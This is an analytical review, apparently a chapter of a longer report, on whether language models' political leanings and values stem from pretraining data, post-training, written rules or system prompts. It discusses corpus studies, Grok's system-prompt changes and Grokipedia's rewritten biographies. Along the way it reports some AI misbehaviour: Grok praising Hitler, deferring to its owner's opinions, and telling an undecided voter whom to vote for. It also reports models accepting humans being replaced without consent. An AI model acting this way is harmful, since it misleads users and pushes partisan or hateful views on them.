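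In all four studies, the base models came from different developers and differed in design, size or training procedure as well as in pretraining text. A lasting difference between Llama and Qwen therefore shows that something about the base model survives, but not that the choice of text caused the difference. *Alignment Pretraining* avoided that problem, but it used one kind of post-training, and its questions were mainly about AI safety.

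In a full test, researchers would train one model design on two selections of text, then give each base model two kinds of post-training, with several runs of each. They would ask the resulting assistants about subjects that the fine-tuning conversations covered and subjects that those conversations never mentioned. If the base models' differences vanished on the covered subjects but persisted on the others, each account would be right about part of the assistant's character. If the differences vanished on all subjects, the people who choose fine-tuning conversations would have far more influence over that character than those who choose pretraining text.

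## Do a model's politics come from its data?

Political opinions are easier to trace to training text than most other parts of a model's character, because much political writing takes a recognisable side and researchers can look for the same sides in a model's answers. But few developers publish their training data, so the widest comparison so far covers only three families of openly documented models.

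### Left and right in the training text

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the data behind Falcon2, Pythia and the smaller version of OLMo 3. They chose these models because their pretraining corpora do not overlap, so shared pretraining data could not explain a common political leaning. The figures here come from the study's 2026 revision. The team drew about 500,000 random documents from Dolma 3, OLMo 3's main pretraining corpus, and about 200,000 from most of the other datasets. They excluded code and mathematics datasets and non-English documents.

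Two language models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, then labelled each document left, right or neutral. They were instructed to consider partisan vocabulary (such as "death tax" or "estate tax"), agreement with Democratic or Republican positions, and what the document emphasised or left out. If only one model chose left or right, its label counted. If one chose left and the other right, Gemma's label counted.

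| Training data | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example conversations | OLMo 3 supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
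| Pairs of answers | OLMo 3 preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, although at least 93% of each dataset was neutral.

The classifier made many mistakes. On 2,923 news articles that people had already labelled, it found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On 145 documents from the Allen Institute's training data, it found 81% and 89%. It missed a larger share of the left-leaning text in both tests, so the true left-to-right ratios may be higher. If it missed documents in Dolma 3 at the same rates as in the news test, the corrected ratio there would be 1.77 × 0.75 ÷ 0.59, or about 2.25.

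False alarms are harder to correct for. The classifier gave a partisan label to 14% of the neutral news articles but to only 6% of all documents in Dolma 3, so it must make this mistake less often on ordinary web text. But because nearly all documents are neutral, even a low error rate could account for a sizeable share of the partisan labels, and nobody knows whether the classifier mislabels more neutral documents as left or as right.

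Ceron and colleagues also counted pages from well-known American news sites. In Dolma 3, left-leaning outlets supplied 85% of the pages from outlets with a known leaning. This is weaker support than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list counted as left-leaning. A corpus with the same number of pages from every outlet would have taken 79% of them from left-leaning outlets.

These ratios could arise without anyone preferring left-leaning text, since people may have written more of it on the web. The study did not sample the unfiltered web, so we can't tell from it how much of the skew came from filtering. RefinedWeb and The Pile, which the researchers call the least curated corpora, had higher ratios than OLMo 3's, so heavier filtering did not go with a stronger skew here. Ratios can also differ a good deal between one developer's models. The Allen Institute's corpora for OLMo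 2 had about 2.8 and 3.1 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. The figures for the next generation, OLMo 3, were 1.77 and 1.66, although the team optimized its data mixture for test scores rather than political balance.

The skew was strongest in the fine-tuning conversations, which the developer controls most closely. Stereotypes, discrimination and respectful language are among the most common topics in the politically leaning text in these conversations. Some of the skew therefore probably comes from examples that teach the assistant to refuse prejudiced requests, since a classifier may well count those examples as left-leaning.

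### A correlation over eight issues

To connect the text with the models' opinions, the team used eight policy issues. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy. On a test set of 200 documents, its precision, the share of its labels that were right, averaged 78%. People found the task hard too. Two annotators agreed closely about environmental protection (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less about budget cuts (0.48). For each issue, the researchers calculated

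stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents).

In RefinedWeb, for example, 2,044 documents supported liberal social policies such as minority rights and 641 opposed them, which gives a stance of 0.52.

The researchers then asked the models about 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. One was that all parents should have free childcare for at least three days a week. They gave each model 72 versions of every statement, 30 times each, and averaged the answers into a score between −1 (always against the policy) and 1 (always for it).

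Across seven pairings of a model with its data, the correlation between the model's scores and the data's scores averaged 0.88, where 1 means the scores fall exactly on a rising line and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The highest was 0.96, for OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning, and the lowest was 0.66, for Pythia, which gave many unusable answers. OLMo 3's base model already had a correlation of 0.92 with its main pretraining corpus, which Ceron and colleagues take as a sign that the match between data and model forms during pretraining.

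Each of these correlations rests on eight points. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and Pythia's does not. The 95% confidence interval for Falcon2's 0.88 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Five of the seven pairings involve versions of OLMo 3, so they are not independent confirmations.

The wording of the issues is a bigger difficulty. The left-leaning answer is to support four of the policies and oppose the other four, as the published counts for two of the corpora show:

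| Policy | Left-leaning answer | Stance in RefinedWeb | Stance in The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | Support | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society | Support | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Larger welfare state | Support | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | Support | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Restricting migration | Oppose | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | Oppose | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Budget restraint | Oppose | −0.41 | −0.47 |
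| Free-market economics | Oppose | −0.49 | −0.47 |

A corpus and a model that both lean left will tend to have positive scores on the first four policies and negative scores on the rest, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Suppose a corpus had a stance of 0.5 on each of the first four and −0.3 on each of the others, and a model scored 0.8 and −0.4. The correlation would be exactly 1, because two points always lie on a line, even if the model had picked up only a general leaning. The real results contain some finer detail. For instance, most of the datasets and most of the models had weak stances on law and order. But much of the 0.88 correlation may show only that the models and their data lean the same way.

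Nor can the figure tie a model to its own corpus. Falcon2's answers correlate at 0.88 with RefinedWeb, and RefinedWeb's stances correlate at 0.956 with Dolma 3's. It follows mathematically that Falcon2's correlation with Dolma 3, on which it did not train, is at least

0.88 × 0.956 − √[(1 − 0.88²) × (1 − 0.956²)] ≈ 0.70,

and it could be as high as 0.98. The researchers themselves describe their correlations as associative rather than causal.

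### Different curators, similar politics

The four pretraining corpora leaned the same way on all eight issues, and their stances had an average correlation of 0.96. The wording of the issues inflates this figure too, but RefinedWeb and The Pile remain similar under a stricter calculation. Reversing the sign on the last four policies, so that a positive number always means the left-leaning answer, lowers their correlation only from 0.997 to 0.98. The two corpora are similar in which issues have a strong slant and which have a weak one, as well as in the general direction.

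This is evidence against strong claims about the influence of individual curators. Three organisations assembled the corpora using different sources and filters, so the results would probably have varied more if the politics of a few engineers largely determined what a corpus supported.

But the engineers might all have had similar politics, and comparing their corpora could not reveal a preference they shared. The comparison also cannot separate shared taste from shared raw material, since all the corpora are mostly English text and draw heavily on the web. The strength of the stances did vary. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of 32 comparisons between OLMo 3's two corpora and the other two, and on free-market economics one pair's stance was roughly twice as strong as the other's. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation does not change the direction of a corpus's politics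 but does change its strength on some issues.

### Training on one side's text

An earlier experiment deliberately chose text for its politics, which none of those developers had set out to do. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained copies of two small models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of similar size. Three held news articles and three held Reddit posts, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning collection of each. The team removed posts that a classifier judged hateful, to test the effect of respectable partisan writing.

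They measured each model with the political compass test, which turns reactions to 62 statements into a social score and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. RoBERTa's social score fell from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts, a large shift in the liberal direction. Most shifts were much smaller:

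| Text added to RoBERTa | Average change in social score | Average change in economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 1.60 | 0.90 |
| News articles | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The researchers worried that someone could make a model politically extreme by training it on more partisan text and repeating that text more often. When they tried this with RoBERTa, its economic score stayed near the centre and its social score did not approach either end of the scale.

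Because the team controlled the text, this is better evidence of cause than a correlation would be. It also suggests that a model's earlier pretraining limits how far later text can shift it, since even a wholly partisan collection usually moved a score by only a point or two on a 20-point scale. But these models were tiny by present standards and could not hold a conversation, so the researchers tested whether RoBERTa agreed with a statement by having it fill in the blank in "I ___ with this statement". They also concede that critics fault the compass test for vague statements and unclear scoring.

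The partisan text also affected practical tasks. After Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, the left-leaning versions were generally better at recognising attacks on Black and LGBTQ people, while the right-leaning ones tended to do better on attacks against white people. The gaps were small. On attacks against Black people, for example, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0. Versions trained on one side's text were also stricter about misinformation from the other side's media. A company that used such a model to moderate posts could introduce a political bias into its decisions.

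The same study compared 14 existing models and found that those related to BERT were more socially conservative than the GPT models. It suggests this may be because BERT learned partly from books, while the later models learned mostly from web pages, which tend to be more liberal than older books. If that is right, a developer who adds books for their prose may also be making a political choice.

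### Which news outlets models prefer

A model can also show a political leaning in the sources it chooses. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models on 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that lists a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article for each event. When they had to choose one article per event, most models, especially the larger ones, favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets.

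When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, so that a right-leaning article appeared to come from a left-leaning outlet, the models' choices largely followed the name. Hiding the names reduced the skew. Telling the models not to favour any source did little, and sometimes made the skew worse. A test that showed outlet names and attributed every choice to an article's politics would overstate the models' preference for left-leaning arguments. The models may have learned the outlets' reputations for reliability. Favouring an outlet for its reputation need not be a political preference, although people's views of those reputations often divide along party lines.

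To see whether the pretraining data explained these preferences, the team searched ten widely used corpora for documents that mentioned an outlet together with the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low with the models, while CNN and the BBC appeared in few and ranked high. The count doesn't distinguish praise from criticism, however, and some of the documents that mentioned Fox News may have criticised it. The search therefore rules out only the simplest explanation, that models favour the names that appear in the data most often beside words of praise.

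Post-training also has an effect. Two models built from the same Llama base model but post-trained differently had markedly different preferences. Khan and colleagues suggest that models from different developers rank outlets alike because much of their web data is the same, but did not establish the cause.

### What Grok's instructions changed

Elon Musk has openly tried to change the politics of Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI (now called SpacexAI). He has done this through the system prompt, the written instructions that a developer places before every conversation. In June 2025 he also announced a plan to change the text Grok trains on. There is good public evidence about his use of the system prompt.

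In 2025, the *New York Times* tested how xAI's system prompts had affected Grok's political answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. To recreate earlier versions of the chatbot, they used xAI's API and added the system prompts that the company had used at different times.

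The chatbot's owner wanted it to be more conservative. By 11 July, the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, particularly those about government and the economy. FlowingData (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that the answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

Grok's answers to some questions changed abruptly. In May, it declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the instructions of 6 July, which told it to be "politically incorrect", it named the left. Grok had also called misinformation and disinformation the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and WUSF (2025) reports that the new answer was low fertility rates, one of his concerns. Later in July, xAI told Grok not to trust the mainstream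 media blindly. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes users' complaints about a similar instruction.

In early July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the next update moved Grok's answers significantly to the left and that xAI reversed the shift within days. Pretraining a large model again would have taken weeks, so the speed of these changes points to instructions rather than new pretraining. Grok also sometimes looked up what Musk had said about a subject before answering, which is another way for an owner's opinions to reach users without passing through the training data.

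xAI also sold a version of Grok to businesses without these editorial instructions. On the same questions, The Decoder reports, its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. That version is the best available guide to the politics that training had given Grok by mid-2025, and they do not seem to have been Musk's. His plan to change the data was then only weeks old, however, so the test could not have measured its effect.

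### The plan to rewrite the training data

Musk said that Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and that xAI would then retrain the model on the result. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, he complained that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage". He also asked X users to submit "divisive facts" for the training, by which he meant statements that were politically incorrect but true. Somebody has to decide what counts as an error, and Musk had already accused Grok of "parroting legacy media".

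The plan was extremely ambitious, but developers such as the K2 Team already use its technique of having models write or rewrite training text. A filter can only keep or remove an article about immigration, but a rewriting model can change what the article implies while keeping its subject and most of its facts.

No public evidence shows that xAI carried out the plan. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which the company updated in August for Grok 4.6, describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text from sources including public web pages, posts on X, licensed material and conversations with users. The company also used synthetic data from its own models, including Grok 4.3, and gives ordinary reasons for it, such as the scarcity of training text in some subjects and languages. The document does not mention a rewritten corpus.

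That omission is weak evidence either way. xAI's description of its synthetic data is so broad that it could cover rewritten web pages, and X is the only website the company names as a source of crawled text. It says it filtered the data for "quality and safety" but defines neither word. It has also sued to block a Californian law that requires developers to summarise their training data (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

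### Grokipedia's politicians

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes, is the nearest thing to a public sample of the rewriting. xAI launched it in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. A month earlier, Musk had said that Grok would identify what was true, partly true, false or missing in a source such as a Wikipedia page, then "remove the falsehoods, correct the half truths and add the missing context" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Prospect calls the site a fork of Wikipedia, meaning that it uses Wikipedia's freely licensed articles as a template.

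Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of American politicians. They covered 1,162 people in February 2026 and 1,614 in November, five days after the midterm elections. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that the author supported conservatives and the probability that the author supported liberals. An article's lean is the average of the first minus the average of the second. In February, 89% of the Republicans had a more conservative biography on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, and the Republicans' average lean was 0.126 higher on Grokipedia. For Democrats, the average difference was almost zero, and 53% had a more conservative biography on Grokipedia. The November results for the same people were nearly identical.

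Party explained less than ideology. For 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, the researchers used a standard score based on voting records, which is negative for liberals and positive for conservatives. The more conservative the politician, the more conservative the author seemed, and this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. On average,

change in lean from Wikipedia to Grokipedia = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score.

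A politician with a score of 0.5 moves right by about 0.18, and one with a score of −0.5 moves left by about 0.05. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia pushes politicians on both sides further from the centre rather than favouring a party. They suggest that the model may write about each politician as that politician's supporters would.

The formula also tilts to the right. A politician in the middle, with a score of 0, moves right by 0.067, and only those with scores below about −0.3 move left. Overall, Grokipedia's biographies are therefore more conservative than Wikipedia's as well as more polarised. The comparison does not show which encyclopedia is closer to neutral. Fortune cites a 2024 report by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found that Wikipedia tended to mention prominent left-leaning politicians more positively.

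The measure also does not reliably distinguish description from endorsement. Wikipedia says that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a bill restricting abortion. Grokipedia's version of the sentence begins by calling him "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier gave a probability near 0 that the author of the first sentence supported conservatives, and near 1 for the second. The added phrase may describe DeWine accurately, though "pro-life" is also the term opponents of abortion use for themselves.

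Other studies had more mixed results. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of 1,394 pairs of articles, cites earlier research that found mostly left-leaning framing in both encyclopedias, with Grokipedia modestly further right. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia's articles on members of Congress and the British Parliament tended to cite weaker sources. Two entries it examined closely, on Keir Starmer and the Democratic congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, gave more prominence to controversies than Wikipedia's did. Those entries do not read as if supporters wrote them, so the pattern Koch and Posztos found holds on average but has exceptions.

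Grok's rewriting showed little sign of favouring the Republicans Musk backed, as it might have if it simply passed on his preferences. Koch and Posztos compared 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 with 31 in similarly contested races where it had not. The first group's biographies moved right by 0.172 and the second's by 0.156, a difference that chance could easily explain. Musk chose the aim, but Grok's own tendencies in generating text may account for much of the result. An owner who has a model rewrite a corpus could therefore end up with a slant that nobody requested.

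Nothing public shows that xAI or any other company has trained a model on Grokipedia. SpacexAI's summary does not mention Grokipedia, but the company's crawler collected public web pages until June 2026, about eight months after Grokipedia went online, so some of its articles could have entered the data. Other developers' crawlers could also have collected them.

AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, and heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* describes ChatGPT answers that drew on it. A chatbot can draw on the site by searching the web while it answers, without having trained on it. The chatbot's readers still receive Grok's version of events, including any errors. Grok now suggests and approves most changes to the articles, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), and Lawfare reports edits that waited more than six weeks for review.

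If Grokipedia is in a training corpus, its effect depends partly on how much weight it gets. Assuming 5,000 tokens per article, the launch version would come to about 4.4 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. A developer could increase its influence by repeating it many times or saving it for the end of training, where Tice and colleagues found that a similarly small share of text had a large effect. Outsiders could look for traces of Grokipedia by asking a model without web access about mistakes and turns of phrase that appear only there.

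## Do different labs' models differ because of their data?

Different companies' assistants sometimes give very different answers to the same question. Anthropic reports that when a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for prices based on equity, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. Differences in pretraining data could explain such a split, but so could differences in post-training, in the companies' written rules for their models, or in their system prompts.

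### Choosing between two values

The pricing question comes from a large comparison by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Huang, Durmus and colleagues had extracted from Claude's conversations with users. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had language models write more than 410,000 scenarios that set the two values in a pair against each other. In one, a user wants a punchy paragraph promising the board that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. The team kept about 300,000 scenarios that differed enough from one another to draw different behaviour from the models.

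Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each question, Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale running from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and an automated step matched every answer to a point on the scale. The team then calculated

disagreement = the larger of the two standard deviations of the models' scores, one for each value.

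The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, as when six models score 5 and the other six score 2. In more than 70,000 scenarios, most of the models diverged substantially.

To find out what each model put first, the researchers took 43,960 high-disagreement scenarios. Claude Opus 4 named the values that set each model's answer apart from the others, and a program sorted these into 26 categories. In many categories the models grouped by developer:

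| Developer | Models tested | Values its models expressed more often |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | Ethical responsibility, intellectual integrity |
| OpenAI | 5 | Efficiency and resource optimisation, professional and technical excellence |
| Google | 1 | Emotional depth, critical thinking |
| xAI | 1 | Emotional depth, critical thinking |

The groupings for Anthropic and OpenAI are more convincing than those for companies with only one model in the study, because a habit seen in one model may not be shared by the company's other models. The method also exaggerates the differences a user would see, because it counts only scenarios chosen for disagreement between models. A Claude model both wrote the scales and named the values, using categories that came from Claude's conversations.

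In other categories, including business effectiveness and social equity, models did not differ clearly by developer, although some models expressed a value 4.5 times as often as others. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that companies pay less attention to these values when they train a model's character. If that is right, deliberate training produced the company styles in the table. A company's pretraining corpus would explain those styles less well, because models that shared a corpus should also have resembled each other on business effectiveness. This argument isn't decisive, since a company can change its corpus from one model to the next. Zhang and colleagues list pretraining data, alignment data and written specifications as possible sources of the differences, but did not test which mattered.

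Models from the same company also disagreed a great deal. The five Claude models diverged strongly in 20,790 scenarios and the five OpenAI models in 26,295, even though OpenAI trains all its models to follow the same published specification.

### Political differences

Grok is the clearest political outlier. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios, on subjects such as a union drive or a proposed halfway house. Each scenario had four stages, with growing pressure to take a side. Three judge models, two of which were also being tested, rated the answers on five traits coded as liberal and five coded as conservative. The weighted total runs from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal).

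Seven models averaged between 25 and 39, with Claude lowest and Llama highest. Grok 4.1 averaged −7.81, but its scores had a standard deviation of 30.83 across the scenarios. A 95% confidence interval for its average runs from about −22 to 7, so the test puts Grok well to the right of the other seven models but does not establish that it is right of zero. Elsewhere the paper gives Grok's score as −17.84 and −22.7, without reconciling the figures.

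When Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a deliberately balanced answer, the judges scored it 15.5, so zero is not the neutral point on this scale. Relative to 15.5, the seven models are 9 to 23 points to the left and Grok is about 23 points to the right.

Some of Grok's distance from the others comes from its manner. The scale counts moral certainty as conservative and nuanced pragmatism as liberal. In the trait-by-trait results, Claude's total is 27.59 and Grok's is −17.84, a gap of 45.4 points. The contributions of those two traits are

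moral certainty: (17.87 − 10.04) × 1.0 = 7.8 points

nuanced pragmatism: (17.75 − 10.16) × 0.875 = 6.6 points.

Nearly a third of the gap therefore reflects how firmly Grok argued, which a blunt left-winger would share.

The pattern is less consistent on particular issues. Grok opposed a $25 minimum wage, a local halfway house and a carbon tax, but Claude also opposed the first two and DeepSeek also opposed the carbon tax. All eight models would have let a speaker with extreme views give a talk, and none favoured teaching gender theory in elementary schools. When an undecided voter in one of Zhang's scenarios demanded a one-sided recommendation, the earlier Grok 4 told them to vote for Kamala Harris.

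### Claude's favourite books

The evidence about taste is informal and covers only Claude. The essay *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing* lists favourites that Claude named when asked. The books included *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, *The Remains of the Day*, *Invisible Cities* and *A Pattern Language*. The musicians included Radiohead, Miles Davis and Björk, and the films included *Spirited Away* and *Casablanca*. The essay says, without giving figures, that Claude's answers varied significantly when it was asked again but kept the same general feel.

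*Aesthetically Phenotyping the Claudes* collected writing from six Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, instead of asking for their favourites. The writing came from 100 conversations with each model, using prompts as bare as "Stream of consciousness. Begin." or a single full stop. Each of the six models then read samples, without being told which model had written them, and suggested 20 books, 20 albums and 20 films to match. Opus 4.6 chose 20 of each from the pooled suggestions, favouring works that several models had nominated and aiming for variety.

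No two of the six shelves were the same. This may be only weak evidence that the models differ, because the project built one shelf per model, and two shelves for the same model might also have differed. Claude models also made every nomination and every final choice, so any taste that all Claudes share would influence all six shelves, and nobody could distinguish it from the taste of the model under study.

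Claude's picks include *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*. People recommend both books constantly online, where any developer's crawler would collect the recommendations, so Claude could name them without any influence from the tastes of Anthropic's staff, though they are also books one might expect to find in a software engineer's home. One test would be to put the same questions to GPT and Gemini models, many times and in different words. If they named the same books, Anthropic's choice of text would be an unlikely cause, but if they named different ones, the cause could still be post-training rather than the choice of text. *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing* argues that a developer who wants a specific character must supply a large amount of good data about that character, and that a vague persona produces only crude stereotypes.

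### Where models agree

Several tests have found that different labs' models agree more than they differ. Gundlach (2026), in *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, asked models from several developers about the long-term future, the running of an AI company and the allocation of charitable money. Their preferences were "surprisingly similar". The models were relatively comfortable with digital minds replacing biological humans, in some cases without consent, and with people handing decisions to AI in return for large enough welfare gains. They generally rejected bargains with rogue AIs and preferred a world with many powers to one dominated by a single power.

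The models disagreed more sharply about human authority, where Anthropic's models stood out, and about how to enforce a pause in AI development. They also differed in how large a welfare gain they required. Gundlach describes the work as exploratory. It took about two weeks and was designed to cost less than $20 to run, and the answers had not yet been checked to see if they stayed the same under other wordings.

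*Do LLMs Have Desires?* made models choose between pairs of outcomes and found their preferences "generally pretty similar". For example, all of them favoured saving more lives over fewer, and human lives over animal lives. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, most models split money equally with a stranger and showed a stronger dislike of inequality than people do in similar experiments.

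Many of these are questions most people would agree on too, so a curator's outlook has little room to show. Models differ more on questions about themselves. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* asked 22 models from five developers how they would want to be modified. All rejected plainly harmful changes, such as becoming deceptive. But Anthropic's models strongly preferred changes associated with alignment, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.72, whereas Grok 4.1's correlation was 0.037, indistinguishable from zero. Post-training is the most likely explanation, because companies have strong reasons to train their models on this subject.

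### How much one company's models vary

A gap between two companies' models means little unless it exceeds the gaps within each company. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, gives a baseline for Claude. It examined 309,815 conversations, in 20 languages, in which users gave Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 a subjective task. Anthropic merged its list of 3,307 values into 339, had Claude mark which ones appeared in each conversation, and looked for values that tended to occur together. It controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

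The analysis produced four axes, which together captured 15% of the variation. They run from deference to caution, from warmth to rigour, from depth to brevity, and from candour to execution (producing a polished, confident result). Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference by 0.14 standard deviations and warmth by 0.17. Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24 and depth by 0.23.

These differences are small. On the first axis, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 are 0.38 standard deviations apart. If both models' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be the more cautious of the two about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were identical. Still, the profiles matched what users and staff had noticed, such as Opus 4.7's tendency to hedge. Anthropic says each model results from slightly different character training and many other fine-tuning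 decisions, and that character training probably helped shape the differences.

The values Claude expressed varied by language, with the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. Two people who asked about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might get different impressions of how good it was. The same three models answered in every language, so differences in model design cannot explain the pattern. Anthropic suggests that the cause may be its training data, including fine-tuning data as well as pretraining data. Some languages have far more text than others, and some may be overrepresented in professional writing, which may carry different values. Anthropic does not yet know which properties of the data matter. Claude may also be following the conversational manners of each language.

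The study covered only Claude, so it can't show whether GPT or Gemini models would fall outside this range. To find out, other companies would have to run the same analysis on their own users' conversations.

### How the test changes the score

Changing the task around a question can change a model's answer more than rewording the question does. For *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. The models chose between two options either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. One experiment compared 15 countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. The context changed the choices significantly in 37% of 300 comparisons. For one Llama model, the researchers also tested paraphrasing the question, which made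 a significant difference in 10% of comparisons, and changing the randomness of the output, which did so in 5%.

In another experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money and AI systems gaining computing power. They ranked the outcomes in much the same order in all five contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But the exchange rate, which is how much of one outcome a model treats as worth one unit of another, varied. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when the context was a school essay. It did so for two regions in a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

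Rankings of different companies' models can change with the context. In a side experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write about 100 topics and scored the text for emotions and personality traits. No trait produced the same ranking in every context, although the models' scores were close together to begin with. Context also mattered in the Federal Reserve paper, where the models kept more for themselves when the researchers hid the social side of the money-splitting game.

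Trhlik and colleagues suggest that models draw on different values from pretraining in each context, because Reddit users and newspaper journalists write from different outlooks. They found the effect in models from American, French and Chinese developers, and take this as a sign that it comes from pretraining. If they are right, comparing company averages would miss one way that pretraining text shapes values. But they tested only finished models, and all of those developers also train their models to adapt to the task at hand, which could produce the same effect.

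Questionnaire scores also depend on how the test is given. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (*Navigating the digital spectrum*, 2026) gave the political compass test to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, using 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other settings, in 14 languages. Changing the language alone often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale. The order of the answers can matter far more. If "strongly disagree" always comes first, a model that always picks the first option gets a social score of 4.36, which looks distinctly authoritarian.

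Debevc and colleagues cancelled this bias by averaging over reversed versions of the answers. But averaging also puts a model that ignores the statements in the exact centre, which makes it look like a moderate. They therefore also counted how often a model's most probable answer was left-leaning on economic statements and libertarian on social ones. A model that ignored the statements would score 0.50 on this measure.

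| Model | Economic statements | Social statements |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The smallest Gemma model had no detectable political leaning. Among the rest, size made more difference than the developer. The largest Gemma and Qwen models were within 0.04 of each other, although one was built by an American company and the other by a Chinese one. Comparing a small Gemma model with a large Qwen model could therefore easily make a difference in ability look like a difference in politics.

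Instructions can also hide a model's political leaning. When the researchers told the largest Gemma model to act as a centrist, the share of its economic answers that were "strongly" worded fell from 0.61 to 0.21, but the share that leaned left fell only from 0.71 to 0.64.

### Why company comparisons cannot isolate the data

Suppose a careful test does find a stable gap between the models of companies A and B. As a simplification, it is a sum:

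gap = effect of pretraining data + effect of post-training + effect of written rules + effect of system prompt + chance.

A 20-point gap between two labs' models could come entirely from their data, or it could equally combine a data effect of −10 with a post-training effect of +30, in which case the data narrowed the gap. Testing more companies does not help, because each one adds a single new measurement and several new unknowns. The earlier experiments that gave Llama and Qwen the same preference training also showed that the two effects may not simply add together.

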